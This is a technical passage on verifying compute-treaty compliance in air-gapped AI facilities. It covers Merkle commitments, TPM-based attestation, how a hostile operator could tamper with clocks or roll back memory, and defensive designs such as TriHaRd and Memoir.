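*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*root* = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

The verifier receives only the 32-byte root. If the verifier later asks for record 3, the operator supplies the record along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The verifier hashes the record to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and checks that the result matches the root it already has. With four records, a proof needs two supporting hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. For all 21.6 million records, 25 hashes (800 bytes) are enough to prove any one record, because 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million.

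For daily commitments the tree can be even smaller, with only one entry per chip, because each chip's latest hash covers everything it has written. Sending the 10,000 latest hashes separately would take 320,000 bytes a day, while the root takes 32. Ninety daily roots come to 2,880 bytes, which would fit on a few printed pages. Proving that a particular chip's latest hash is covered by a given root takes 14 supporting hashes, or 448 bytes.

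The verifier does not need to trust the computer that builds the tree. If the operator computes a root wrongly, or from false hashes, it will later be unable to match the chips' records to that root. The treaty should fix each chip's place in the tree, so that chip 4,127 always has entry 4,127 and the operator cannot leave a chip out without being noticed.

A hash conceals a record only if outsiders cannot guess what the record contains. If a finding can only be "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the verifier knows every other field, the verifier can hash both versions and see which one matches. The chip can prevent this by adding a random value to each record and keeping that value secret until the record is shown.

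On day 90 the inspectors could check the entire log inside the facility, on a computer they had brought. If the operator allowed them to see only a sample, they could pick chips at random. Suppose the operator had committed to records that it could no longer produce for 100 of the 10,000 chips. A random sample of 450 chips would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of those 100. If records were missing for only one chip, the chance of finding it would be just 4.5%. A clean second log would pass even a complete check, since its records, links and signatures are all valid.

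### Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation

Network engineers have also tried to date a device's reports without sending it a nonce each time. In *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (TUDA), Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues (2022) proposed an IETF standard intended partly for devices that cannot always reach the internet. A device can produce evidence at any time, and a verifier can collect and check it much later. Fuchs and colleagues argue that the evidence could cross "diode-like" equipment and serve as a trustworthy log of a device's past states, which is close to what an air-gapped facility needs.

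TUDA in its published form relies on a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements and keys, keeps a relative clock and signs reports. Many servers contain one. As the computer loads each piece of software, it hashes that software and passes the hash to the TPM, which combines it with a running total:

new total = H(old total, hash of the software).

This is the same chaining as in the log above, except that the TPM holds only the latest total and an ordinary file holds the list of software. The file needs no protection because a verifier can repeat the calculation from the list. If anyone has altered or reordered the entries, the result will differ from the total that the TPM signs.

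The TPM's clock is a *tick counter* that starts from zero each time the computer starts and counts intervals of perhaps 10 milliseconds until the power goes off. The TPM also picks a random number at each start to identify the session, so that nobody can pass off tick readings from an earlier session as current. On request, it signs the current tick count together with two values from outside, one meant as a nonce and the other as data. A facility could use the data field for the hash of its latest log record, although TUDA leaves the field blank.

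Ticks measure only the time since the computer started, so the device has to relate them to calendar time. It does this with a *time-stamp authority*, a trusted service that signs whatever hash it receives together with the current time. The TPM first signs its tick count, which Fuchs and colleagues call "left". The device sends a hash of the signed count to the authority, which returns a signed timestamp. The TPM then signs a second tick count, called "right", using a hash of the timestamp as the nonce.

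This is a small case of the two bounds. The authority's signature covers the left reading, so the TPM must have made that reading before the timestamp. The right reading contains the timestamp, so the TPM must have made it afterward. If *L* and *R* are the two readings and *T* is the authority's time, then a later event at tick reading *K* happened between

*T* + (*K* − *R*) and *T* + (*K* − *L*),

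apart from any drift in the tick counter. Suppose the left reading is 1,000 seconds, the timestamp is noon and the right reading is 1,002 seconds. Something that the TPM signs at 4,600 seconds then dates from between 12:59:58 and 13:00:00.

The last step links the time to the state of the software. Whenever the running total changes, the TPM creates a new signing key that works only until the total changes again, and it certifies that restriction with its permanent attestation key. A tick reading signed with the restricted key therefore shows which software the computer had loaded at that moment. The TPM checks the total each time it uses the key, so it cannot produce a new signature for a stale total. This is better than signing a stored finding, but the total records only what the computer loaded. It would not change if someone subverted a program that was already running, and it does not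 record the work the program sent to an AI accelerator.

For newer TPMs, Fuchs and colleagues replace the restricted key with an ordinary signed report of the running total. They add a second clock reading afterward to show that nobody had moved the clock forward.

### TUDA behind an air gap

The name is a little misleading for this purpose, because only the evidence travels one way. Relating the ticks to calendar dates requires sending a hash to the authority and receiving a timestamp back. Fuchs and colleagues say that both making and checking the evidence depend on the authority as a trusted third party. If the authority were a server on the operator's own network, the operator could set its clock and obtain any date it wanted.

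The authority could instead remain at the verifier's headquarters and communicate by courier. Suppose the TPM takes its left reading on day 0, the authority stamps the hash on day 1, and the courier brings the timestamp back on day 2, when the TPM takes its right reading. The verifier can then date every later record in that session only to within two days. The operator could delay the courier but could not hide the delay, because the gap between the left and right readings would grow by the same amount. In this respect TUDA is safer than the epoch markers of the previous section, because a chip without a clock cannot tell when a marker is late.

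That advantage would disappear if the facility let timestamps in but nothing out, because no left reading would reach the authority and a late timestamp would look like a prompt one.

An inspector could bring the timestamp authority into the building as a laptop with its own clock and signing key, and complete the exchange in minutes. If eight accelerators share each server, the example facility would have about 1,250 TPMs. The operator could combine all their left readings into a Merkle tree and have the laptop stamp the root, so one timestamp would cover every server. The draft does not describe this shortcut, but its security argument would still hold if the operator supplied each reading's place in the tree. Leaving the laptop behind would allow more frequent exchanges, but the verifier would have to protect its clock inside the operator's building for 90 days.

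Restarts are the main problem between visits, because each one resets the ticks to zero and breaks their link to the calendar. A single exchange dates a whole session, including the part before the exchange, since the verifier can count backward as well as forward. Suppose a server restarts on days 40 and 55. The inspectors' exchange on day 0 dates the records up to day 40, and their exchange on day 90 dates those from day 55 onward. The session between the two restarts had no exchange, so the verifier can't date its records this way.

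If the chip's hash-linked log continues across restarts, the verifier can still tell that the middle session fell between days 40 and 55. If the log's ticks also show that the session lasted 14.5 days, the session must have begun during the first half of day 41, and the verifier can date each of its records to within 12 hours. If the session had lasted only five days, the uncertainty would be ten days. The verifier learns less about a server that the operator often switches off, so a treaty might limit how long a server could stay off without an explanation.

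Fuchs and colleagues suggest that a device keeping an audit log should produce new evidence about once a minute. If each of the 10,000 chips wrote a 200-byte record that often, the 90-day log would grow from 4.3 to about 259 gigabytes, although the daily root would still be 32 bytes. Because a TPM is slow, they also recommend at least ten seconds between pieces of evidence. That leaves about 80% of the TPM's capacity for other work, so each piece seems to take roughly two seconds.

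TUDA remains a design on paper. Its last draft, from July 2022, expired on 11 January 2023 without becoming a standard. The draft's security considerations section contains little more than "TBD", and the draft reports no tests against an operator trying to cheat. It asserts that the TPM's hardware will detect attacks on the tick counter, but a treaty verifier would want to see that tested. A treaty therefore could not adopt TUDA as a finished standard. The expiry does not show that the idea is wrong, however, and the argument from the left and right readings does not depend on the IETF's approval.

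### Signatures that have to last

A treaty archive might be needed to settle a dispute ten years after a chip signed a verdict. By then, somebody may have found a way to calculate the chip's secret key from its public key. Anyone with that method could forge a verdict for any past date, and the signature would pass the check, even if the key had never leaked from the chip.

Recent discoveries make this a practical concern. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed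 to resist quantum computers. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had said that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" without posing an "immediate and widespread threat".

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST did not name an affected algorithm either, and that it seems to have been expressing confidence in light of separate research that Anthropic had already published. The public therefore cannot tell whether the unpublished weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips and TPMs use. Treaty designers still have to allow for that possibility, because laboratories outside the United States also do such research, as Anthropic and OpenAI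 note, and the operator in an arms-control inspection may be a state with its own codebreakers and strong reason to keep a discovery secret.

NSA warns that owners may find it difficult or impossible to update the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which a device's other security depends. It advises them to list the digital signatures they use, buy equipment that can accept new algorithms, and plan to replace hardware where necessary. The security developer Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only two kinds of signature, RSA-2048 and P-256. The official statements do not identify either as broken. But if one were broken, a facility full of such TPMs would have to rely on the other, and if both were broken, it would need new hardware.

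Larger signatures would also make the log bigger. ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of one of the post-quantum standards, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes. Using it for every hourly record would increase the 90-day log from 4.3 gigabytes to about 103. But each record contains the hash of the one before, so a chip could sign once a day and let that signature cover the previous 24 records, which would reduce the log to about 7 gigabytes. The chip would have to keep the running hash inside its protected memory until it signed, so that the operator could not substitute different records during the day.

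A log also needs some protection for records that a chip signed before its algorithm failed. Fuchs and colleagues use *forward authenticity* to mean that a later compromise of a device's long-term key does not cast doubt on what the device authenticated earlier. Their method is to record the evidence in much less time than anyone would need to compromise the key. In an air-gapped facility, the record has to be somewhere the operator cannot rewrite it, so a commitment again has to leave the facility.

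Suppose the operator learns on day 60 how to calculate its chips' keys. If nothing has left the building since day 0, the operator can forge the whole log. If a root has left every day, it can forge only the records that no root yet covers, because anything older would have to match a hash already in the verifier's files. The evidence for the older records' age would then depend on the hash function, even if the signatures could be forged. SLH-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards that the companies describe as unaffected, builds its signatures entirely from hashes, which is indirect reassurance about hash functions. The verifier should still choose a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, since the operator builds the tree and could otherwise prepare two sets of records with the same root in advance.

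Before an old signature algorithm becomes unsafe, the verifier can use a newer algorithm to sign its archive again, covering the records, the old signatures and the roots together. That would satisfy the verifier, but in a dispute the operator might accuse it of inventing a root later. Both governments could guard against this by signing each root on the day it leaves the facility and each keeping a copy.

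## Laboratory evidence on clocks

A facility would need much less contact with the outside if the verifier could trust a clock inside it. Even a cheap clock keeps time well enough to date a daily verdict if nobody tampers with it. But the operator owns the clock, and the few experiments on clocks with hostile owners had much less reassuring results.

### How a chip keeps time

Nearly every digital clock starts with an *oscillator*, usually a piece of quartz that vibrates at a steady rate. A counter then records how many cycles have passed. As Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of digital clocks, explain, the count begins at an arbitrary moment, when the power comes on. Software has to turn it into a date:

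time now = starting time + ticks ÷ ticks per second.

A computer normally gets its starting time from a network, which then keeps correcting its clock. Many computers also have a *real-time clock*, a small separate circuit with a battery, which keeps the date while the power is off. In an air-gapped facility, nothing corrects either clock between visits.

An operator can falsify any term in this sum. A false starting time shifts every date by the same amount, and a change to the count makes the clock jump. Falsifying the number of ticks per second is subtler. If a processor's counter rises by 2.9 billion a second but the software divides by 3.19 billion, each real second counts as 0.91 seconds, and the clock runs 9% slow even though its crystal works correctly.

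### Natural drift over 90 days

The error of a free-running clock is

error = drift rate × elapsed time.

Engineers usually give the drift rate in parts per million (ppm). A clock that is wrong by 10 ppm, or 0.001%, is off by almost a second a day, according to *Clock Quality*, a guide to network timekeeping. At 20 ppm, the error between two inspections is

0.00002 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 156 seconds.

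If the operator can slow the clock by 10%, the error is

0.10 × 90 days = 9 days.

On day 90 the slowed clock reads day 81, so a clean verdict signed after a banned run ended could carry a date from the middle of the run. An error of two and a half minutes would be too small for this.

Temperature accounts for much of the drift in a plain crystal. Microwave Journal's *Selecting Quartz Oscillators with High Frequency Stability vs Temperature* gives 10 to 15 ppm for plain quartz between −40 and +85 °C. A temperature-compensated oscillator adds a correcting circuit and can reach 0.1 to 0.3 ppm over the same range. The chip maker NXP says each of its real-time clock modules stores a record of its own crystal's behavior, measures the temperature and applies the matching correction.

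Crystals also change with age. John Vig's 1992 report for the US Army, *Introduction to Quartz Frequency Standards*, lists temperature-compensated oscillators as ageing by 0.5 ppm a year, with an overall accuracy of 2 ppm over a year. Oven-controlled oscillators, which keep the crystal at a constant temperature, are far more accurate. Atomic clocks are more accurate still because they tune their output to a frequency at which atoms change state. Microchip sells a chip-scale atomic clock that takes up less than 17 cubic centimeters and uses less than 120 milliwatts.

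| Clock | Specified error | Error after 90 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quartz, −40 to +85 °C | 10–15 ppm | 78–117 seconds | Microwave Journal |
| Temperature-compensated quartz, −40 to +85 °C | 0.1–0.3 ppm | 0.8–2.3 seconds | Microwave Journal |
| Temperature-compensated quartz, over a year | 2 ppm | 16 seconds | *Introduction to Quartz Frequency Standards* |
| Oven-controlled quartz, over a year | 0.01 ppm | 0.08 seconds | *Introduction to Quartz Frequency Standards* |
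| Chip-scale atomic | 0.0009 ppm a month from ageing, 0.0003 ppm from temperature | About 0.013 seconds | Microchip |
| Rubidium atomic, over a year | 0.0005 ppm | 0.004 seconds | *Introduction to Quartz Frequency Standards* |

The calculation for the chip-scale clock is slightly different because ageing changes the drift rate. If the rate is correct on day 0 and worsens by 0.0009 ppm a month, it is off by 0.0027 ppm on day 90 and by half that on average, which adds up to about 10 milliseconds. Temperature could add two more. Microsemi's *SA.45s CSAC Options 001 and 003* (2018), a datasheet for a clock of this type, warns that ageing may become unpredictable after long continuous operation. A verifier that left such clocks running for years would therefore have to keep checking them.

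A recently calibrated clock can be more accurate than its yearly rating for a while. Meinberg, which makes time servers, rates its temperature-compensated model at 0.1 ppm after a day without a satellite signal. This one-day rating is weak evidence of the clock's accuracy over the following 89 days.

Nasrullah and Anwar give much higher estimates of drift. They write that a machine cut off from its time server may drift by several minutes a day with cheap quartz and by a few seconds a day with an oven-controlled crystal. Three minutes a day is about 2,100 ppm, more than a hundred times the specification for plain quartz. They offer no measurement for either figure, so the specifications are probably the better guide to an undisturbed clock. Even at three minutes a day, a clock would drift only four and a half hours over 90 days. That would make the times on hourly records unreliable, but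 a daily verdict would still be within a day of its true date.

### When the owner wants the clock to be wrong

Changing the room's temperature would shift a clock very little. The specification for plain quartz allows an error of about two minutes over 90 days at temperatures from well below freezing to 85 °C. To shift the clock by whole days, an operator would have to tamper with it in some other way.

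Nasrullah and Anwar's survey lists several ways to tamper with a clock. Other researchers have used a laser to shift a crystal's frequency, although the survey does not give the size of the shift. Abnormal voltages can corrupt the software's calculation of the time. Some processors have a register that adds an offset to the counter so that several virtual machines can share one chip. Privileged software can misuse this register, and the operator of a data center already controls that software. The operator could also replace an oscillator outside the chip's package, so a treaty should require the oscillator to be sealed inside.

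A trusted execution environment (TEE) does not remove the problem. In Intel SGX, a TEE built into some Intel processors, the protected program depends on the untrusted operating system for its timers and network connection. ARM TrustZone, another TEE design, has a secure counter and timer, but their security depends on the software that manages them. Nasrullah and Anwar list 22 vulnerabilities found between 2018 and 2023 in the TEE software for Nvidia's Tegra chips, 17 of them critical. Tegra chips are not data-center accelerators, so the count shows that this kind of software can have serious flaws, but it is not an estimate for the chips in the example facility.

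The survey is better evidence that these weaknesses exist than of how many hours or days an operator could gain from them. Component specifications don't show how much time could be gained either, because they describe clocks in ordinary use. In *Time as an Attack Surface*, a white paper from the security company NCC Group, Davis makes a similar criticism of industrial safety standards, which typically plan for random clock failures and drift but not for an adversary who adapts to the tolerances.

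### The clock in a Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip on which TUDA relies, contains a protected clock. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the Trusted Computing Group's specification for these chips, defines two time values. "Time" counts the milliseconds since its circuit last gained power. "Clock" resumes from a saved value after a restart, and the machine's owner can set it forward but not back. Installing a new owner resets Clock to zero but also makes an ordinary signing key unusable, so the operator could not sign a second history with the same key.

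A TPM's clock must run within 15% of the true rate, which allows an error of 13.5 days over the 90 days between inspections. Software with the owner's authorization can also adjust the rate by up to 15% to correct an inaccurate oscillator. If the clock's error and the adjustment are in the same direction, they compound, and Trusted Computing Group puts the worst case at 32.5%, or about 29 days over the same period. A typical TPM may be far more accurate than these limits require, but the operator of an inspected facility is the TPM's owner and can authorize the adjustment.

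Three more fields help a verifier to judge a reading:

- *resetCount* goes up each time the TPM starts afresh.
- *restartCount* goes up when the TPM resumes from suspension, and after some other interruptions that leave part of its state in place.
- *Safe* is a flag that is off when the reading might repeat an earlier one.

The flag is necessary because a TPM may save Clock to permanent memory as rarely as once every 70 minutes. If the power fails just before a save, Clock restarts from the old value and can repeat up to 70 minutes of readings. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that an adversary who holds the machine can exploit this to stop time in effect. But the reset count would expose this, because the machine could run for at most 70 minutes between resets, and holding Clock still through 90 days of computing would take more than 1,850 of them. In reports signed with some keys,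 the TPM hides the count by adding a fixed secret number, but the verifier can still see how much the count has risen since the last visit.

Moving Clock forward is more useful to a cheating operator. On day 10, while a server's chips were still compliant, the operator could advance Clock one day at a time and collect 80 clean verdicts in an afternoon. The verifier could detect this from Time, which the command that sets Clock forward does not change. If Clock had advanced by 80 days and Time by three hours, with no resets, the dates would be false. Ordinary TPM reports contain Clock but not Time, so the verifier would have to require the command that signs both. The operator might then restart the server before each step and claim that the server had been off for a day, but the operator would have to explain 80 resets.

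Trusted Computing Group promises that nobody can forge a timestamp from the past, assuming nobody physically attacks the TPM. This promise rules out winding Clock back, but it is weaker for a treaty because a Clock that has fallen behind will still date signatures too early. As a partial remedy, the group suggests in its specification occasional countersignatures from outside time-stamping services, which would serve the same purpose as TUDA's timestamps. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists later editions of the specification, including one from March 2025, and a treaty would have to cite the edition that its TPMs follow.

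### Triad, and how one fast clock spread

Intel has retired the function that once gave programs inside SGX trusted time. On newer processors, these programs can read the processor's counter directly, but the operating system can interrupt a program at any moment, and someone may change the counter before the program resumes. To address this, a system named T3E takes the time from a TPM and lets the program use each reading only a limited number of times. If the operator holds back new readings, the program stalls and its users may notice. In an air-gapped facility, nobody outside is waiting for the program's output, so inspectors would discover the delay only later, from gaps in the log.

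Triad, a design from 2023, has several TEEs keep time together:

1. Each TEE measures the speed of its counter by exchanging messages with a remote time authority.
2. It keeps time from the counter until something interrupts it.
3. After an interruption, it treats its own time as suspect and asks the other TEEs for theirs.
4. If another TEE's time is later than its own, it adopts the later time. Otherwise it keeps its own and adds the smallest possible step, so that time never runs backward.
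5. If none of the others can answer, it goes back to the time authority.

Triad's designers assumed that the operating system on every machine might be hostile, but their paper contains no tests under attack. Bettinger, Rivière and colleagues (2025), in *COoL-TEE*, chose Triad as the time source for a search system. The original code is closed, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, wrote their own version from the published description. They ran three TEEs and a time authority on one 32-core machine and attacked one TEE.

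Even without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 ppm, and one drifted by 210 ppm. At 110 ppm, a clock would be off by about 14 minutes after 90 days. NTP, the internet's standard protocol for setting clocks, allows 15 ppm. Bettinger and colleagues attribute the drift to Triad's calibration, which measures the counter's speed over about a second, whereas NTP takes between 16 seconds and 36 hours.

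The attack delayed some of the calibration messages to and from one TEE. In one test its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second, and in another it gained 113. Over 90 days, these errors would put the clock 8 days behind or 10 days ahead. The service stayed as available as before, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The fast clock's error spread to the two honest TEEs. For the first 104 seconds of that test, they had almost no interruptions and kept good time. The researchers then made interruptions frequent, as in the original Triad experiments. The honest TEEs began requesting the time and adopted the later time they received from the compromised TEE. Their clocks first jumped ahead by about 35 milliseconds and jumped again after later interruptions. A slow clock did not spread in this way, because the compromised TEE caught up whenever it requested the time from the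 others. But an operating system could keep it slow indefinitely by not interrupting it.

Two of Triad's assumptions failed. The first was that calibration messages would arrive promptly, although the attacker controlled their delivery. A delay of a tenth of a second ruins a one-second measurement but would change a day-long one by only about 1 ppm. The second was that a later time is safe. Triad's rule keeps clocks from going backward, but it also makes the whole group follow its fastest member, which happened on a small scale even with no attacker present.

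### TriHaRd's repair

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) changes both of these features. A TEE measures its counter against the time authority over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, and afterward makes only small corrections. The other TEEs can confirm its time but cannot set it. Before the TEE gives anyone the time, its clock must agree with the authority's and with those of enough other TEEs, which must also confirm the agreement. It repeats the check with the other TEEs after 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so the operating system can no longer isolate it by not interrupting it.

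TriHaRd needs at least 2*f* + 1 machines to withstand *f* compromised ones. The tests used three machines or three TEEs on one machine, so each setup could tolerate one attacker. Undisturbed clocks stayed within a millisecond of the correct time and ran within 0.3 ppm of the correct rate. When the researchers attacked one TEE to slow its clock, the clock's error stayed within 130 microseconds. In the comparable test of Triad, the clock lost 93 milliseconds every second.

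The 130-microsecond figure follows from how often the TEE has to check its time. The attacker could run the clock about 69 ppm slow, which put it roughly 100 microseconds behind after 1.5 seconds. The clock then had to jump forward to pass the next check, and a jump of more than 100 microseconds would have set off an alarm. These jumps interrupted the service, so the attacked TEE was available only 60% of the time. When the clock ran fast, it failed the checks and the TEE stopped giving the time.

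This is a large improvement, but the evidence is narrow. TriHaRd reports attacks that its own designers chose and ran on a single machine. Its tests across several machines had no attacker. TriHaRd also assumes that an attacker would want the clock to stay available, but an operator under inspection might prefer the clock to stop if the operator could blame a fault.

Newer Intel and AMD processors can protect an entire virtual machine, including its counter, from the software that manages the host. This may make Triad's cooperation unnecessary on such machines, although researchers are still looking for weaknesses in them. The protection would not help against an operator who replaced the oscillator that drives the counter.

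### When every machine has the same owner

TriHaRd's good results depend on an honest majority and on a time authority outside the attacker's control, and the example facility has neither. TriHaRd could tolerate 624 compromised machines among the facility's 1,250 servers, but the operator owns all 1,250. If the operator slowed every server's clock by the same amount, the clocks would still match exactly. As with TUDA, an on-site time authority would depend on the operator's network, and using a courier to reach one elsewhere would be far too slow for these checks.

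The 130-microsecond limit therefore does not apply to an air-gapped facility. The attack on Triad is more relevant, because it required control of only one machine's software and network traffic, and the operator controls both on every machine. The clock error it caused may not be as large on an accelerator with a sealed oscillator and a fixed tick rate, which would have no calibration messages to delay. None of these studies tested an AI accelerator, so they can't show how far an operator could shift the clock of a well-protected one.

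### Checking one clock against another

Davis recommends comparing several independent time sources and investigating any disagreement instead of quietly correcting it. In the example facility, this could catch an operator who tampered with only some of the clocks. Suppose the operator used 500 of the 10,000 accelerators for a banned run and slowed their clocks by 10%. If every accelerator recorded the same facility-wide value each day, those 500 would date the last value to day 81, while the rest would date it to day 90.

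If the operator slowed all 10,000 clocks, comparing them would not reveal the tampering. Using different types of clock would make this harder, because the operator would have to alter a quartz crystal, a TPM and an atomic clock by the same proportion at the same time. Davis also suggests monitoring temperature and voltage for signs of interference, and treating a clock as suspect if it changes faster than is physically plausible. Both ideas could help, provided the sensors were sealed in with the clock so that the operator could not falsify their readings too.

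### Recalibration at each visit

An inspector's own clock provides the independent time source that the facility lacks, and she can use it to detect changes far smaller than a nine-day lag. If she matches the timer to her clock within a second at each visit, she knows the timer's average rate over the 90 days to about 0.26 ppm. A chip that ran 12 ppm fast over the last 90 days gained 93 seconds, and it should gain about the same over the next 90. She can then ignore the steady drift and look only for changes in the drift rate, allowing for temperature and age.

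With better clocks, an inspector could detect smaller changes. According to Electronic Design, the chip-scale atomic clock also has an input that synchronizes it to an outside reference within 100 nanoseconds. An inspector could use this input with a portable reference clock, but the operator could use it too, so the inspector would have to seal the input before leaving. The extra precision is hardly worth the trouble for daily verdicts, because an error of 156 seconds does no harm.

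A correct reading still leaves open the trick of slowing the clock and then speeding it up again before the inspectors arrive. If the operator can change the clock's rate by a fraction *r* in either direction, and the inspectors come every *T* days, the largest error it can hide this way is

*r* × *T* ÷ 2.

With *r* at 10% and visits every 90 days, the clock is 4.5 days behind on day 45. It would be 6.75 days behind at the 15% that a TPM's owner may adjust, and 78 seconds behind at 20 ppm. Visits every 30 days would reduce the 4.5 days to 1.5. Recalibration thus detects a lasting change in a clock but only limits the error from a temporary one, and that limit can be calculated only if *r* is known. If the operator can stop a clock and later set it forward, the hidden error can be almost as long as the gap between visits.

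Daily contact would help here too, even in only one direction. If every record must contain the nonce for its day, a chip whose clock is three days fast reaches "day 30" on day 27, when the nonce for day 30 does not yet exist and so cannot be in the record. A slow clock would pass this test, because the operator can hold the nonces back, but a daily outgoing hash would expose it. On day 30, a clock that is three days slow reads day 27, so the hash sent that evening cannot cover a record dated day 30.

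## Laboratory evidence on counters and stored state

A monotonic counter can show, without a clock, that reports are missing, repeated or out of order. Engineers have built and tested many such counters, mostly for commercial software whose users worry that a computer's owner might undo a payment or retry a password.

### Reconciling the count

Suppose the chips in the example facility report hourly, and at each visit the inspectors have every chip sign a new nonce together with its counter. One chip's counter read 4,210 on the last visit and reads 6,370 on this one. The chip has therefore made

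6,370 − 4,210 = 2,160

reports since the last visit, and the operator has to produce one for every number from 4,211 to 6,370. The total also matches the 24 × 90 reports that the inspectors would expect.

| What the inspectors find | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Every number from 4,211 to 6,370, once each | The log is complete |
| No report 5,290 | The operator deleted it, or the power failed |
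| Two different reports numbered 5,290 | The operator restored old memory or ran two copies of the reporting software |
| A final reading of 6,130 | The chip made no reports for 240 hours, or its timer ran slow |
| A final reading below 4,210 | Somebody reset or replaced the counter |

A complete log can still mislead. The count would be the same if the chip had made all 2,160 reports in one afternoon. The count also cannot reveal a second device, so an undeclared chip could carry out the banned training run while the declared one counted from 4,211 to 6,370 without a gap.

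### How an operator rolls back memory

A program in a TEE loses its working memory when the power goes off. To preserve its state, the program encrypts it with a key that only that machine can use, and the operating system stores the result on disk. This is called *sealing*. After a restart, the program can confirm that it wrote the state it gets back, but not that this state is the latest version.

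*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that guards a bank balance of 300. The program pays out 100 and then 200, which leaves nothing. The machine's owner then restarts it from the copy saved when the balance was 300, and it pays out again. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, describes the same kind of adversary, who cannot corrupt a program but can return it to an earlier state and give it different inputs.

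A rollback attack requires a restart. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rollbaccine* that a running program can check what it reads from disk against a hash in its protected memory. An attacker therefore crashes the program first, and after it restarts, the program cannot tell a rollback from an ordinary crash.

A program can use a hardware counter to tell an old saved state from the latest one. It increments the counter, adds the new number to its state, then seals and saves the state. When it restarts, it compares the saved number with the counter.

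The counter would prevent the operator who keeps two logs from hiding a banned run. Suppose the operator copies the chip's memory after report 5,289, carries out a ten-day banned run that the chip records in reports 5,290 to 5,529, and then restores the copy. The last report in memory is now 5,289, but the counter reads 5,529, so the chip can detect the mismatch and stop. If it continues from 5,530 instead, the inspectors will find 240 reports missing.

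Chu and colleagues call a system *rollback-detecting* if it always detects old state, and *rollback-resistant* if it can also recover and carry on. A system that can only detect a rollback stops working after one. This stops the chip from signing a false history, but an operator might welcome a chip that no longer reports. A rule like the draft treaty's for broken chips would keep such a chip on the register.

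Some rollbacks are legitimate, such as restoring a backup after a bad software update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues for making rollback secure and auditable instead of forbidding it. Under a treaty, the chip could record each restoration as a numbered event while the counter keeps increasing.

### When the power fails between two writes

Raising a counter and saving the program's state are separate operations, and the power can fail between them. If the counter reaches 5,290 but the newest saved state contains 5,289, the program will reject that state as old. No newer state exists, so the program can never run again. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) identified this as the main flaw in simple counter schemes.

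Letting the program resume from 5,289 would solve the crash problem but make cheating possible again. If report 5,290 was about to record a banned run, the operator could cut the power, clear the workload and restart the chip. The chip would then examine a clean workload and issue a favorable report numbered 5,290.

Memoir replaces the number with a running hash of every request the program has received, chained like the records in the log. Before acting on the latest request, the program writes this hash to the permanent memory of the machine's TPM. After a crash, the program accepts the previous state only together with that same request. Memoir also requires programs to be deterministic, meaning the same state and request always produce the same result, so the operator gains nothing by making the program repeat its work.

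To use this method for verdicts, a chip would have to include its workload finding in the request. Otherwise it would examine the workload again after the crash and might reach a different finding. The operator could still cut the power after the examination, just before the hash reached permanent memory. But the operator would have to do this every hour, or 240 times in a ten-day run, and the restarts would show up in the TPM's reset count.

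Parno and colleagues supported the design with a machine-checked proof of 5,816 steps and a working implementation. The implementation added 76 milliseconds to each request, which would be trivial for a chip that reports hourly. They assumed that the attacker controlled the machine's software, disk and power but could not mount sophisticated physical attacks, which a state operator might well attempt.

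A second version of Memoir reduces wear on the permanent memory by keeping the running hash in a TPM register, which clears when the power goes off, and copying it to permanent memory just before shutdown. A backup battery gives the machine time to do this. If the operator disconnects the battery and pulls the plug, the register clears, but one bit in permanent memory still indicates that the register should contain a hash. The program detects the mismatch and stops, so the operator can disable it but cannot return it to an earlier state.

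In *Ariadne* (2016), Strackx and Piessens describe the general requirement that, after an interruption, a program must either recover its last stored state or stop if it detects tampering. An inspector would also want a stopped program to leave a record of why it stopped.

### Fuses, flash memory and security chips

The simplest counter is a row of fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn out but never restore. Each increment uses one fuse, so an hourly counter would need 8,760 fuses a year. Fuses are better suited to rare events, such as firmware upgrades or restarts. Counting restarts would be useful in itself, because an operator who rolls back a program's sealed state has to restart the program.

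The eMMC standard for embedded flash storage includes a *Replay Protected Memory Block*. The storage chip shares a secret key with the processor and accepts a write only if the processor has used that key to authenticate both the data and the current count. The chip then raises the count. According to *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data from rollback, these counters last much longer and respond faster than those in TPMs or Intel's SGX. After a power failure, the processor has to read the count again to learn whether its last write succeeded.

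Small security chips also contain counters. Microchip's *Counter Command* describes one with a maximum of 2,097,151, which would last about 239 years at one increment an hour. A power failure never makes the counter lose counts, but it may occasionally make the counter advance by more than one. If report 5,290 is missing, the cause could therefore be innocent. Inspectors could ask for a matching restart in the chip's log before accepting a power failure as the explanation, and hundreds of such gaps at one facility would be suspicious.

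When Parno and colleagues tested TPM counters, the specification required a TPM to accept only one increment every five seconds. Writing to permanent memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds, and the memory was expected to last about 100,000 writes. One write a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours, but one an hour would take more than 11 years. If eight accelerators on a server each caused a separate write every hour, the memory would last only about 17 months, so the server should combine their reports into one write.

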